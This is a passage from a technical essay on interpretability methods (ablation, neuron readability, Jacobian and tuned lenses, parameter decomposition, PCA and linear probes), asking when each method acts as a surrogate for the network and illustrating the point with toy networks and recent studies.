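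Patching has the same difficulty with the source input. With −0.4 as the base and −0.9 as the source, patching the second unit has an effect of 1 and patching the first has an effect of 0. With 0.7 as the source, patching the first unit gives an output of 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1, an effect of 2.33, and patching the second gives an output of 0, an effect of −1.33. The output of 1.1 combines two unit values that the network produces on separate inputs but never together, since no input makes both units positive. The choice of site matters too. Patching both units at once gives an effect of exactly 1 for either source, which is correct but doesn't show how much each unit contributes.

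Finally, the researcher chooses what to measure. If the question is whether the output exceeds 0.5, ablating either unit at −0.4 does not change the answer, because 0.4 and 0 are both below the threshold.

Each of these results is a correct statement about the original network under a stated change, and other researchers can repeat it. People make mistakes when they shorten "replacing this unit by its average raised the output" to "this unit matters". *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists causal analyses among the methods that can give plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random. This is unsurprising, since some unit has the largest ablation effect in any network, trained or not. Running the same analysis on an untrained copy is an easy way to find out how large an effect to expect when the network has learned nothing.

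### Can people read single neurons after all?

These methods would reveal a lot about a network if each neuron (a hidden unit of an MLP) had a meaning people could grasp. For years most researchers believed otherwise. Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to seemingly unrelated things. The best-known example, in the image network InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features must overlap. If that is right, researchers have to fit a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the features before studying them. However, polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. Shi and colleagues note that even features with directions at right angles, which do not overlap, produce polysemantic neurons if those directions are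 rotated away from the neurons' axes.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that the field had misread its evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find the circuit that first illustrated superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. On re-examination, no later neuron recovered the car feature from those neurons. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with now-common architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none in the original to 99 to 100 per cent in the retrained version.

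Cammarata reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. The audits count a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". Roughly 90 per cent of poles had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI rated about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Better tools account for part of the change. One neuron that fires on the Titanic also seemed to have unrelated jobs, because the tool looked only at the preceding text. Closer inspection showed that the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" came next.

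The clean last layer of the retrained InceptionV1 shows that crowding was avoidable, but the retrained model is a different network, and anyone studying the original still has to deal with its messy deep layers. The 90 per cent figure describes the network itself, but it depends on how weak an activation must be to be ignored and on what counts as one job. Cammarata says so and treats the number as a rough pointer. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarized coverage in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of how a top model works.

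In a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model whose MLP layers are divided into many small "experts", with a router that sends each token to a few of them. On each run they ablated the weakest 92.2 per cent of expert-neuron activations, and the model's prediction error (its loss) rose by only 2.9 per cent. They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. Given a description, a judge model could tell passages on which the neuron fired from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. In another test, the judge simulated the neuron's strong activations token by token, and using its guesses in place of the ablated activations reversed 73 per cent of the damage that such a simulation could reverse. The guesses are a stand-in for the neuron, but they are used to test the description and are not studied instead of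 the neuron.

A small share of neurons can still be a very large number. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same 2.9 per cent limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model had to keep for each token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, which is too many for anyone to read to explain one word. The 92.2 per cent figure also leaves out a shared expert that handles every token. With it included, the model that Tigges and colleagues tested keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons under their rule, not 7.8 per cent.

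*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) examines what a neuron adds to the output as well as what makes it fire. A neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the token "John" both for a question about a password-cracking program (John the Ripper) and for one about the author of a Gospel (John the evangelist). Judged only by what makes it fire, it would look clearly polysemantic. To check such readings, Shone and Dunlap switched neurons off and moved their outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, and its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts were still spread across neurons, and making a model get one wrong usually required changing many of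 them, though the neurons involved were generally related to that fact.

The test checks only whether a neuron does several jobs at once. A neuron that adds "John" in two unrelated contexts passes, and so would one with several jobs that never coincide. The result therefore supports interpreting a neuron within a given context, which is a weaker claim than saying each neuron has one fixed meaning.

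If even the weaker claim holds, researchers need to fit less than they thought. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis as the latents of sparse autoencoders, and used them directly to trace circuits. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many transcoder features match single neurons in both direction and activations. The remaining features vary with the random seed used in training, but they include many interpretable concepts that no single neuron represents. Fitted tools also keep some practical advantages. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons picked without training steered models about as well as trained methods did, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled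 examples.

What researchers can learn from the network also depends on the text they use. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that much of the reason for interpretability was to anticipate problems in unexpected situations. A neuron that behaves simply on ordinary text may not behave simply in those situations. The same problem arises when the |x| network is tested only on positive inputs.

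### An average of the network's own derivatives

The Jacobian lens of Gurnee and colleagues is harder to classify. It starts from the logit lens and corrects for the layers that the logit lens skips. For a single prompt, one can compute how much each number in the final state would change if each number in a middle layer changed slightly. The table of these derivatives is a *Jacobian* matrix, and it comes from the network's own weights. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it:

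J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t].

The average runs over positions t, positions t′ at or after t, and 1,000 prompts resembling training text. The lens converts an activation h_ℓ into token probabilities with softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)). If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. The tuned lens also uses one linear map per layer, but that map is trained to match the network's final output.

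Averaging the derivatives across prompts is meant to isolate what a concept generally disposes the model to say, since a derivative from one prompt also reflects how the model uses the concept in that prompt. In one test, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" in later layers and "seven" in still later ones, although neither number appeared in the output. In roughly the first third of the layers, the readings were mostly noise.

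Averaging derivatives over many inputs can give the wrong output for a particular input. At −0.4, the |x| network's own derivative is −1, and (−1) × (−0.4) = 0.4 is exactly the right output. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) describes something similar in language models, whose computation on a single given input has a nearly exact linear equivalent. But the |x| network's average derivative over inputs between −1 and 1 is 0, so the averaged lens gives 0 for every input. Averaged over positive inputs alone, the derivative is 1, so the lens gives −0.4 at −0.4. These averages depend on the choice of data as much as any fit does, even though computing them involves no error minimization and they differ from the slopes of the best-fitting lines. Between −0.2 and 0.4, for example, the average derivative is 0.33, whereas the least-squares slope was 0.48.

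For this reason, a lens reading needs a separate test in the intact network. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from one of fourteen categories, such as a sport, and then name it. Each token has a *lens vector*, a direction in the activation that represents the tendency to say that token. When the model had chosen soccer, they swapped the activation's components along the vectors for "Soccer" and "Rugby", left everything at right angles to both vectors unchanged, and ran the model's own remaining layers. The model then named rugby.

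Gurnee and colleagues next tested whether lens vectors matter more than other directions carrying the same concept. To get a fuller vector for a concept, they recorded the activation just before the model's answer to "Tell me about" that concept and subtracted the average over 100 other concepts. They then split this concept vector into the best approximation they could build from 16 lens vectors and the remainder. The lens part accounted for a median of only 6 to 7 per cent of the vector's variance. They repeated the swap with each part, scaled to equal size, and counted how often the new item reached the model's five most likely outputs. It did so in 88 per cent of trials with the original lens vectors, 59 per cent with the lens part of the concept vectors, and 5 per cent with the remainder. The remainder's effect fell to zero when they also held the relevant lens coordinates at their original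 values, which kept later layers from rebuilding the concept there.

So about 93 per cent of the variance had almost no influence on which word the model named. This is the same problem in a working language model as in the |x| network, where the direction h₁ − h₂ carried 80 per cent of the variance but contributed nothing to the output. The result does not show that the rest of the variance does nothing. The lens vectors are derived from effects on output tokens, which favours them in a test of naming. And when the model continued a passage in the past tense, it chose suitable words even though "past" never appeared in the lens, so it was using information held elsewhere.

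Whether the lens is a surrogate depends on whether it is used for readings or for swaps. Gurnee and colleagues describe a reading as "equivalent to replacing all subsequent layers" with one matrix. That matrix is a linear stand-in for the later layers, so the claim "this activation disposes the model to say rugby" is at first a claim about the stand-in. In a swap, the original layers compute the output and the lens only supplies directions. Usage leans towards treating the lens as a surrogate, as the interpretability website Neuronpedia offers "pre-fitted" lenses for 36 models on its *Jacobian Lens* page. The page also warns that swaps in smaller models easily overshoot unless the user limits them to fewer layers, which adds another choice to the list above.

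An outside review, *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, reports that the paper's core claims replicated on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, and says the lens will probably be a "useful (but limited)" way of generating hypotheses. One limit is that a derivative describes the effect of small changes. In the |x| network, if we subtract 1 from an input of 0.4, the derivative there gives a predicted output of −0.6, but the real output is 0.6. The size of a change can matter at least as much in language models. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector and added it to a model's activations at four strengths, each of which steered the model towards a different task.

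The lens also affects the findings on neurons, because Shone and Dunlap used it to work out which tokens a neuron's output vector promotes. They ran their ablations on the original network, but the labels "related" and "unrelated" depend partly on an average over a particular corpus.

### Weights split into learned parts

*Parameter decomposition* stays closer to the original network in one respect, because its parts add up to the actual weights. Braun and colleagues began this line of research in 2025 with Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), and Bushnaq and colleagues followed with Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD). *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) introduced adversarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), the first of the three to handle a full language model.

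VPD writes each weight matrix W as a sum of simple matrices plus a correction:

W = Σ U_c V_cᵀ + Δ.

Each U_c V_cᵀ is a *subcomponent*. It reads the activation along one direction, V_c, and writes the result along another, U_c. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can separate overlapping mechanisms. Δ is the part of the matrix that the subcomponents leave out, so including it makes the sum exact.

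The fact that parts sum exactly to a network's weights is, on its own, weak evidence that they reflect how the network works. The first layer of the |x| network multiplies x by the column of weights (1, −1), which can be split into (1, 0) + (0, −1). When x is −0.4, removing the first part, or shrinking it by any amount, leaves the output at 0.4. But the same weights also equal (1, 1) + (0, −2), and in that split both parts are needed for any nonzero x. At −0.4, removing (1, 1) gives 0.8 and removing (0, −2) gives 0. Both splits are exact, but only the first matches the division of labour between the units.

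To favour splits like the first, Bushnaq and colleagues trained the subcomponents together with a second neural network. For every input and position, this second network gives each subcomponent a causal importance g between 0 and 1, where 0 means that the original network should do without it. Training then balances several aims:

- The model's output should hardly change when each subcomponent is multiplied by any number between its g and 1. An important one stays put, and an unimportant one may shrink partly or vanish.
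- The importances should be small, so that few subcomponents count as necessary on any input.
- Each subcomponent should be important on few inputs, which discourages lumping unrelated jobs into one.
- Δ should be small.

The first aim covers every combination of removals, and the |x| network shows why. Suppose a decomposition contained the correct parts plus a useless pair, (0, 3) and (0, −3). Removing the pair together changes nothing, so a test that deletes all unimportant parts at once would accept the decomposition. But removing only (0, −3) drops the output at the input −0.4 from 0.4 to 0. Since nobody can test every combination, SPD samples the multipliers at random. VPD also searches for the multipliers that increase the error most, by repeatedly adjusting them in whichever direction raises it.

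Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters. They split its 24 weight matrices (not counting those for embedding and output) into 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 were still in use after training. On average, only 205 had an importance above zero at a given position. The table gives the loss of the original model and of versions without Δ. The last column shows what share of its training computation the original had used when it reached the same loss as each version.

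| What runs | Loss | Training computation recovered (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 2.71 | 100 |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4 |
| Subcomponents scaled at random, down to their importance at most | 2.84 | 26.9 |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8 |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0 |

The rise from 2.71 to 2.94 is larger than it looks, because the original network had already reached 2.94 after about an eighth of its training. Most of what it learned afterwards needs more than the 205 selected subcomponents.

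The adversarial tests are harsher. They measure the damage as a KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of output probabilities are identical. The divergence from the original was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful multipliers, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. The search can weaken each subcomponent only as far as its importance permits, so the network must depend on some combinations of supposedly unnecessary parts. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that the decomposition is "clearly not at all robust" at 160 steps, and argue that complete robustness might not be desirable either. Still, the claim that "the network uses only these 205 parts here" holds at best for typical removals.

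Such a decomposition is not a surrogate while every subcomponent and Δ is in place, because together they are exactly the original network. Keeping only some of the subcomponents creates a stand-in. A network reduced to 205 subcomponents per position is an altered network with a higher loss, and a separately trained model chose which ones to keep. The choice of where to cut the weights also comes from fitting, as the two splits of (1, −1) show. Shi and colleagues put parameter decomposition in its own family, apart from methods that replace a component with a new function. That seems right for the parts, since each is a piece of the real weights, unlike a transcoder. But the network's mechanisms may not divide along the same lines. One sign in the method's favour is that Bushnaq and colleagues used their knowledge of particular subcomponents to edit the weights by hand and predictably change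 how the model predicts emotions.

A fitted decomposition may have fewer parts than the network has mechanisms. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes VPD as one piece of evidence that MLP neurons are not in superposition, because it left fewer MLP subcomponents in use than there are MLP neurons. The model has 12,288 such neurons, more than the 9,972 subcomponents in all its matrices, including attention. That is consistent with the case for reading neurons directly. But training explicitly rewarded small importances, and the selected parts have a much higher loss than the original model, so some of the missing performance may come from mechanisms that the decomposition never separated.

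## Are principal components and linear probes surrogates?

Most researchers still fit something to a network's activations, typically a few directions, rather than split up its weights. *Principal components* are the directions along which a set of activations varies most. A *linear probe* uses the directions that best predict a label, such as whether a word is a noun. Both are fitted, though they are so familiar that they hardly seem like models. A researcher can use the resulting directions either to observe the network or to change what it computes.

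### Reading through a projection and running on one

The first principal component is the unit vector v₁ for which the projection v₁·h has the largest variance. The next one, v₂, has the largest variance among the directions at right angles to v₁, and so on. The first k components give the reconstruction

ĥ = h̄ + Σ (v_i·(h − h̄)) v_i, summed over i = 1 to k.

The first k principal components of a layer's activations explain at least as much of the variance as any other k directions. A researcher can plot an activation vector h's projections onto these components without changing the network's computation, or can reconstruct an approximation ĥ from the projections and pass it to the next layer in place of h.

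Suppose an activation consists of two independent numbers, (a, b), where a has mean 0 and variance 99, and b is +1 or −1 with equal chance and so has variance 1. The network outputs the sign of b. The first principal component is a, which explains 99 per cent of the variance. If a researcher replaces the activation with its projection onto this component, the output layer receives (a, 0) and gives the same answer for every input, because the discarded 1 per cent of the variance was b, the only number the output depends on.

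A plot of a is still an accurate record of the activations. It misleads only if someone reads it as showing how the network works, because that assumes the missing 1 per cent doesn't matter. We can test this assumption by running the network on the projection, but not by plotting it. The result also depends on the inputs. If a has a variance of 0.5 on some other set of inputs, the first component is b, which explains 67 per cent of the variance, yet the network runs perfectly on it.

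A probe can mislead in a different way. With weights (1, 0), it recovers a from the activation without error, even though the network never uses a.

### Four dimensions for matching brackets

Friedman and colleagues simplified transformers that had learned to match brackets. The training data were 200,000 strings such as ([]{}), with 20 types of bracket nested at most ten deep. To predict a closing bracket, the network has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. The networks had two layers, one attention head per layer, and 32-dimensional activations.

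Friedman and colleagues first projected the second head's keys and queries onto a few singular vectors, which are closely related to principal components. The projected points were arranged by nesting depth, and one direction separated odd depths from even ones. This resembled an algorithm that other researchers had written by hand, in which the first layer computes the depth at each position and the second uses it to find the correct earlier bracket.

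They then computed singular vectors from 1,000 training strings, replaced every key and query in the second layer with its projection onto the first few, and ran the network with everything else unchanged. They also tested the cluster centres and hard attention, which selects a single key. The table shows their results for closing brackets at least ten positions from their matching opening brackets.

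| Test strings | Original network | Projections or clusters | Hard attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar patterns with different bracket types | Perfect | With four dimensions, nearly 100 per cent agreement with the original | Close match to the original |
| New patterns | Nearly perfect | Considerable disagreement with the original | Close match to the original |
| Deeper nesting than in training | About 75 per cent correct | Less accurate than the original | Slightly more accurate than the original |

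A pattern here is the order of opening and closing brackets, regardless of type, so ([])[] and {()}() have the same pattern. The test strings with familiar patterns were all short, so Friedman and colleagues also split the strings with new patterns by length, to separate the effect of novelty from that of length.

The projection kept the distinction between odd and even depths but blurred finer differences, which were rarely needed for familiar patterns. A version with eight dimensions failed at depths 11 and 12, where the original network often succeeded. On new patterns, the simplified networks tended to look back to a bracket that was too early and an even number of levels off. The plots therefore showed the general method correctly but could not show how precisely the original network applied it.

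Studying the hard-attention proxy would lead someone to overestimate the network, whereas studying the projections would lead them to underestimate it. On deep strings, the original network sometimes gave the right bracket the most attention but spread too much over the others, a mistake that hard attention removes.

Friedman and colleagues repeated the test with four-layer transformers that predicted the next character of Java code, simplifying one head at a time. The simplified networks matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, especially for closing brackets and for names that had already appeared in the function. Cutting one head to 16 dimensions reduced agreement on repeated names to 75 per cent in Java and to as little as 61 per cent in the other languages. This head seems to find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what followed it. Deeper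 nesting in Java made no visible difference, perhaps because the context in real code often reveals which bracket comes next.

The networks were small, and a projection fitted to deeper strings might have done better on those strings. But Friedman and colleagues suspected that more data would not always help, because a network may depend on a feature that explains little of the variance, even in data that include the feature.

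### Variance and importance

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small MLP that depends on a low-variance feature. The network was trained to output two properties of the same input, an easy one that is a linear function of the input and a hard one that is highly nonlinear. It got both right on all the held-out inputs, and its output layer used linear classification for both. Yet in the layer just before the output, the easy property explained over 50 per cent of the variance and the hard one only about 5 per cent. A plot of the top principal components showed clear clusters for the easy property and almost none for the hard one.

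The bias arises partly because networks learn easy properties first, and training on the hard property first narrowed the gap. A nonlinear property can also be computed in several ways, which can spread its variance over more directions. The bias affects comparisons between networks too. By a standard similarity measure, a network that had learned both tasks looked much like one that had learned only the easy task and very unlike one that had learned only the hard task.

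Dropping low-variance directions can greatly worsen a language model's predictions. In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) projected the activations in six of GPT-2's twelve blocks onto their highest-variance directions and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would leave the same uncertainty. Perplexity rose from 47 in the intact model to 3,441 with 8 of 768 directions, which explain about 95 per cent of the variance. It was 524 with 64 directions (99 per cent) and still 145 with 256 directions (99.9 per cent).

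Salfati explains this by defining a direction's importance as its variance times the output's sensitivity to it. This fits the (a, b) network, where the output has no sensitivity to a, but not Salfati's own measurements, in which all 768 directions had about the same sensitivity. With equal sensitivity, importance would be as concentrated as variance, and a few directions should have been enough. However, Salfati measured sensitivity with small changes, whereas a projection removes a component entirely, in several blocks at once.

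A high percentage of explained variance can also come from one or two extreme directions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the first principal component explains up to 93 per cent of the variance in the middle layers of the small language model Pythia-160M, compared with 4 to 5 per cent in untrained copies. Its share is 64 per cent after the last layer and 6 per cent after the rescaling that precedes the output matrix. Ablating such an outlier direction can badly damage a model, as Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) note in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*.

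Activations can help predict a model's behavior even when they are not part of the mechanism that produces it. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) examined 270 models trained to classify strings of a single bracket type. The models fell into groups that followed different rules on new kinds of strings. Their activations on familiar strings predicted which rule a model would follow, even when the way it carried out the rule did not depend on those activations. However, predicting which of a few rules a model will follow is easier than predicting every bracket.

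### Probes as thermometers

Principal components ignore what the activations mean. A probe starts from a label that somebody supplies. In its usual form, it computes

softmax(Wh + b),

where W has one row of weights for each possible label and b is a list of constants (not the b of the example). Training adjusts W and b to predict the labels and leaves the network untouched. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers that measure the temperature in many places at once.

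Alain and Bengio fitted linear probes to the image classifier ResNet-50 to measure how well each layer's activations predicted what was in the picture. The error was 99 per cent on the raw image, 94 per cent after the first block and 31 per cent after the last, falling almost steadily in between. No layer can add information about the image, because each one receives only the previous one's output, but later layers make the information easier for a linear classifier to use. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with the same file printed as hexadecimal code. Both contain the same information, but a person in danger could recognise the lion in time only from the photograph.

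A linear probe can score well on an untrained network. In a small network for recognizing handwritten digits, random layers reduced the probe's error from 8 to 2 per cent before training began.

*Probing Artificial Neural Networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) draws on neuroscience to distinguish what different probes can establish. Most probes are decoders, which predict a feature from the activations. An encoder predicts the activations from a feature and measures how much of their variance the feature explains. In the (a, b) network, a decoder predicts a and b equally well, while an encoder shows that a explains 99 per cent of the variance and b explains 1 per cent. Neither probe shows that only b affects the output.

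Ivanova and colleagues also discuss a probe's *expressivity*, meaning the range of functions it can fit. A powerful enough decoder could identify objects from the activity of the retina, but that would not mean that the retina recognizes objects. Neuroscientists call this danger "decoding from the retina". Ivanova and colleagues also cite an experiment in which probes could decode a property that researchers had inserted at random into half of the inputs, so decoding the property was not evidence that it mattered to the task.

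### A test with random tags

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself. The real task was to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the *control task*, Hewitt and Liang randomly gave each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 tags. If "dog" was assigned the adverb tag, it kept that tag in every sentence, so a probe could do well only by memorizing the tag for each word. They defined *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task, in percentage points.

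| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP gained 0.1 points on the real task and more than 20 points on the meaningless one. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, an MLP scored slightly higher with arbitrary rules (93.0 per cent) than with real grammar (92.3 per cent).

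The MLP also often mislabelled words such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as plural proper nouns, a mistake the linear probe made much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP detected a plural ending and a proper noun separately and then combined the two. If so, the probe combined them rather than ELMo. They suggest thinking of probes as craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

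Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can reverse their order. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 versus 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0 points). Hewitt and Liang attribute this to the first layer making it easier to identify the word itself, which helps with both real and random tags.

This explanation also exposes a weakness in the test. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own prompt-based probing method reached 74 per cent on random tags and so looked unselective, although other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that random labels cannot be in the activations. Each tag depends only on the word, so an activation that identifies the word contains the information needed to look up the tag. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020)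 instead measures how compactly one can describe the labels using the activations. This measure penalises complicated probes without needing a separate control task.

Researchers still use control tasks, often adapted to test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) fitted probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would help the model when patched into another run. Early states helped more often, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position alone. The control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 for a Llama model and 0.26 for a Qwen model, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1.

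Barez and colleagues take high selectivity as a sign that the activations "genuinely" encode the property. That is reasonable, but a network can encode a property without using it. The probe for a in the (a, b) network has only two weights and can memorize very little, so it would easily pass a selectivity test.

### Which direction does a probe find?

Even a simple, selective probe depends on the method used to fit it. One common method subtracts the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive examples. Another is logistic regression, which adjusts the weights to classify the training examples as well as possible. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that logistic regression can separate the classes better when their averages are a poor guide to how they differ.

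Difference of means and logistic regression can give very different directions. Suppose the label is the sign of b, and positive examples in the training sample happen to average 4 higher on a and 2 higher on b than negative ones. The difference of means is then (4, 2), so 80 per cent of its squared length lies along a. If the sample is large and varied, logistic regression puts nearly all its weight on b, because b alone separates the classes perfectly.

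In this example, logistic regression finds the direction that the network uses. For language models, *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) prefers the difference of means because earlier work found it more closely tied to the model's outputs. The paper uses that direction to trace circuits but reports accuracy for a different direction, which is corrected for the spread within each class.

A probe's direction can also depend on the random seed. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) examined networks that solve puzzles. For Sudoku, probes for the same property agreed only partly across seeds, with a similarity of about 0.71, where 1 means identical directions. Probes for broken rules in rows, columns and subgrids nevertheless had almost the same direction as one another, which suggests a shared signal. For mazes, several probes were 78 to 85 per cent accurate but had unstable directions.

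The training data matter most when people rely on probes for safety. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that early truth probes, trained on true and false statements, failed on simple negations. They may have learned something that only correlated with truth in the training data. The study therefore evaluates its probes mainly by how well they transfer to other kinds of data. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) also notes that probes that do well on familiar data can generalize unevenly. *Position* (2026), a paper on the science of AI training, recommends testing interpretations on data where the suspected shortcut no longer works.

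### Does a probe stand in for anything?

Probes and surrogates differ in what counts as an error, which is a strong reason not to call a probe a surrogate. A surrogate for the bank's network should reproduce the network's mistakes. A part-of-speech probe should give the correct part of speech even where the language model has gone wrong, because its training labels come from people who know grammar. The features that a probe predicts are, in Ivanova and colleagues' definition, "defined independently from the system". The network also runs exactly as before if the researcher deletes the probe.

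On this view, a probe supports only the claim that a certain kind of classifier can predict the label from the activations. That claim can be true even though the probe's weights were fitted, just as a thermometer can give the correct temperature even though it had to be calibrated.

The comparison fails for expressive probes. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, give an extreme case in which engineers attach a language model to a frozen image network and train it to write captions. The language model is formally a probe, since it predicts a label (the caption) from another network's activations, but nobody would credit the image network with the ability to write English. Restricting probes to linear functions avoids this problem, but linear probes may miss information that the network encodes nonlinearly. Davies and Khakzar note that networks are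 highly nonlinear and that early layers need not make information linearly available.

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that linear probes tend to work on transformers because some of a transformer's own parts, including the output matrix, read the residual stream linearly. To test this, they replaced the usual linear output of a small transformer with an MLP and trained the network on modular division. The network was about 95 per cent accurate, but a linear probe on the same activations was only about 20 per cent accurate. In some runs the network arranged the numbers in a circle, and linear probes worked in those runs too.

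So a linear probe can fail when the information is present, and it can succeed even if the network does not read the same direction. The theorem covers features that a linear part of the network decodes, so it does not apply to a in the (a, b) network. There, a is linearly available, but no part of the network decodes it.

Saurez and colleagues also built probes without fitting any weights. To recognize references to France, they took the activation for the word "France" and subtracted the average over all classes, including France. In LLaMA3-8B, class words matched indirect descriptions of their own class better than descriptions of other classes in 86 to 98 per cent of attention heads, depending on the subject. This method avoids the choice of loss but still requires someone to choose the words.

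A probe trained on human labels is therefore better described as a fitted measurement than as a surrogate, as long as researchers claim only that a classifier can predict those labels from the activations. Researchers often go further and say that the network represents truth, or detects deception, along the probe's direction. They are then using the probe as a surrogate for what the later layers do with the activation, and its accuracy on human labels is no evidence that those layers compute the same thing.

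### A probe trained on the network's own output

The *tuned lens* of Belrose and colleagues makes that substitution openly. Like the logit lens, it turns the activation at a middle layer into a prediction of the next token, but it first applies a fitted linear map and adds a constant:

softmax(W_U norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)).

For each layer ℓ, training adjusts A_ℓ and b_ℓ to minimize the KL divergence between this prediction and the network's final output. Because the labels come from the network, training does not reward the lens for using information that the network does not use. In the (a, b) network, such a lens would not use a, because a does not help predict the output.

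The correction matters because the logit lens has systematic errors. In most layers of the language model GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average predictions differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits, and the tuned lens greatly reduced this difference. But a prediction can be right on average and still be uninformative, as in the |x| network. Before the ReLU, the logit lens gives 0 for every input. A tuned lens fitted there to inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1 gives 1/2 for every input, as does the best straight line. This is exactly the network's average output, but it doesn't help predict the output for any particular input.

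The tuned lens is a surrogate for the later layers under the definition from explainable AI, because it approximates their outputs, is much simpler than they are, and is judged by its fidelity to them. Belrose and colleagues describe it as stitching a middle layer directly onto the output matrix. They also found that lenses fitted to one model carried over well to fine-tuned versions of it. This is convenient, but a lens reading may therefore miss some of what fine-tuning changed.

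Researchers still train tuned lenses for newer models. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) fitted them to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-9B-it and Qwen3-8B, using about 65 million tokens for each. Tuned lenses don't always make activations more readable. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), a restricted version that could only rescale each coordinate was slightly worse than the logit lens on four of six models. *LatentLens* (2026) applied tuned lenses to the activations that language models compute for parts of an image. They were 1.8 percentage points better than the logit lens for one pair of language and image models and worse for the other three pairs. But a tuned lens is fitted to predict the model's output, and it can do that well without producing a sensible description of an image.

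Belrose and colleagues also checked whether the lens depends on the same directions as the network. They searched for the directions whose removal changed the lens's prediction most, then removed each one from the network's activations and ran the remaining layers. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the network had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens and a small one on the network. Directions that affect the network but not the lens are harder to rule out, because the search looked for directions that affect the lens. Even the directions that hardly affected the lens changed the network's output by at least 0.002 bits.

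## Does testing a learned projection by intervention make it part of the network?

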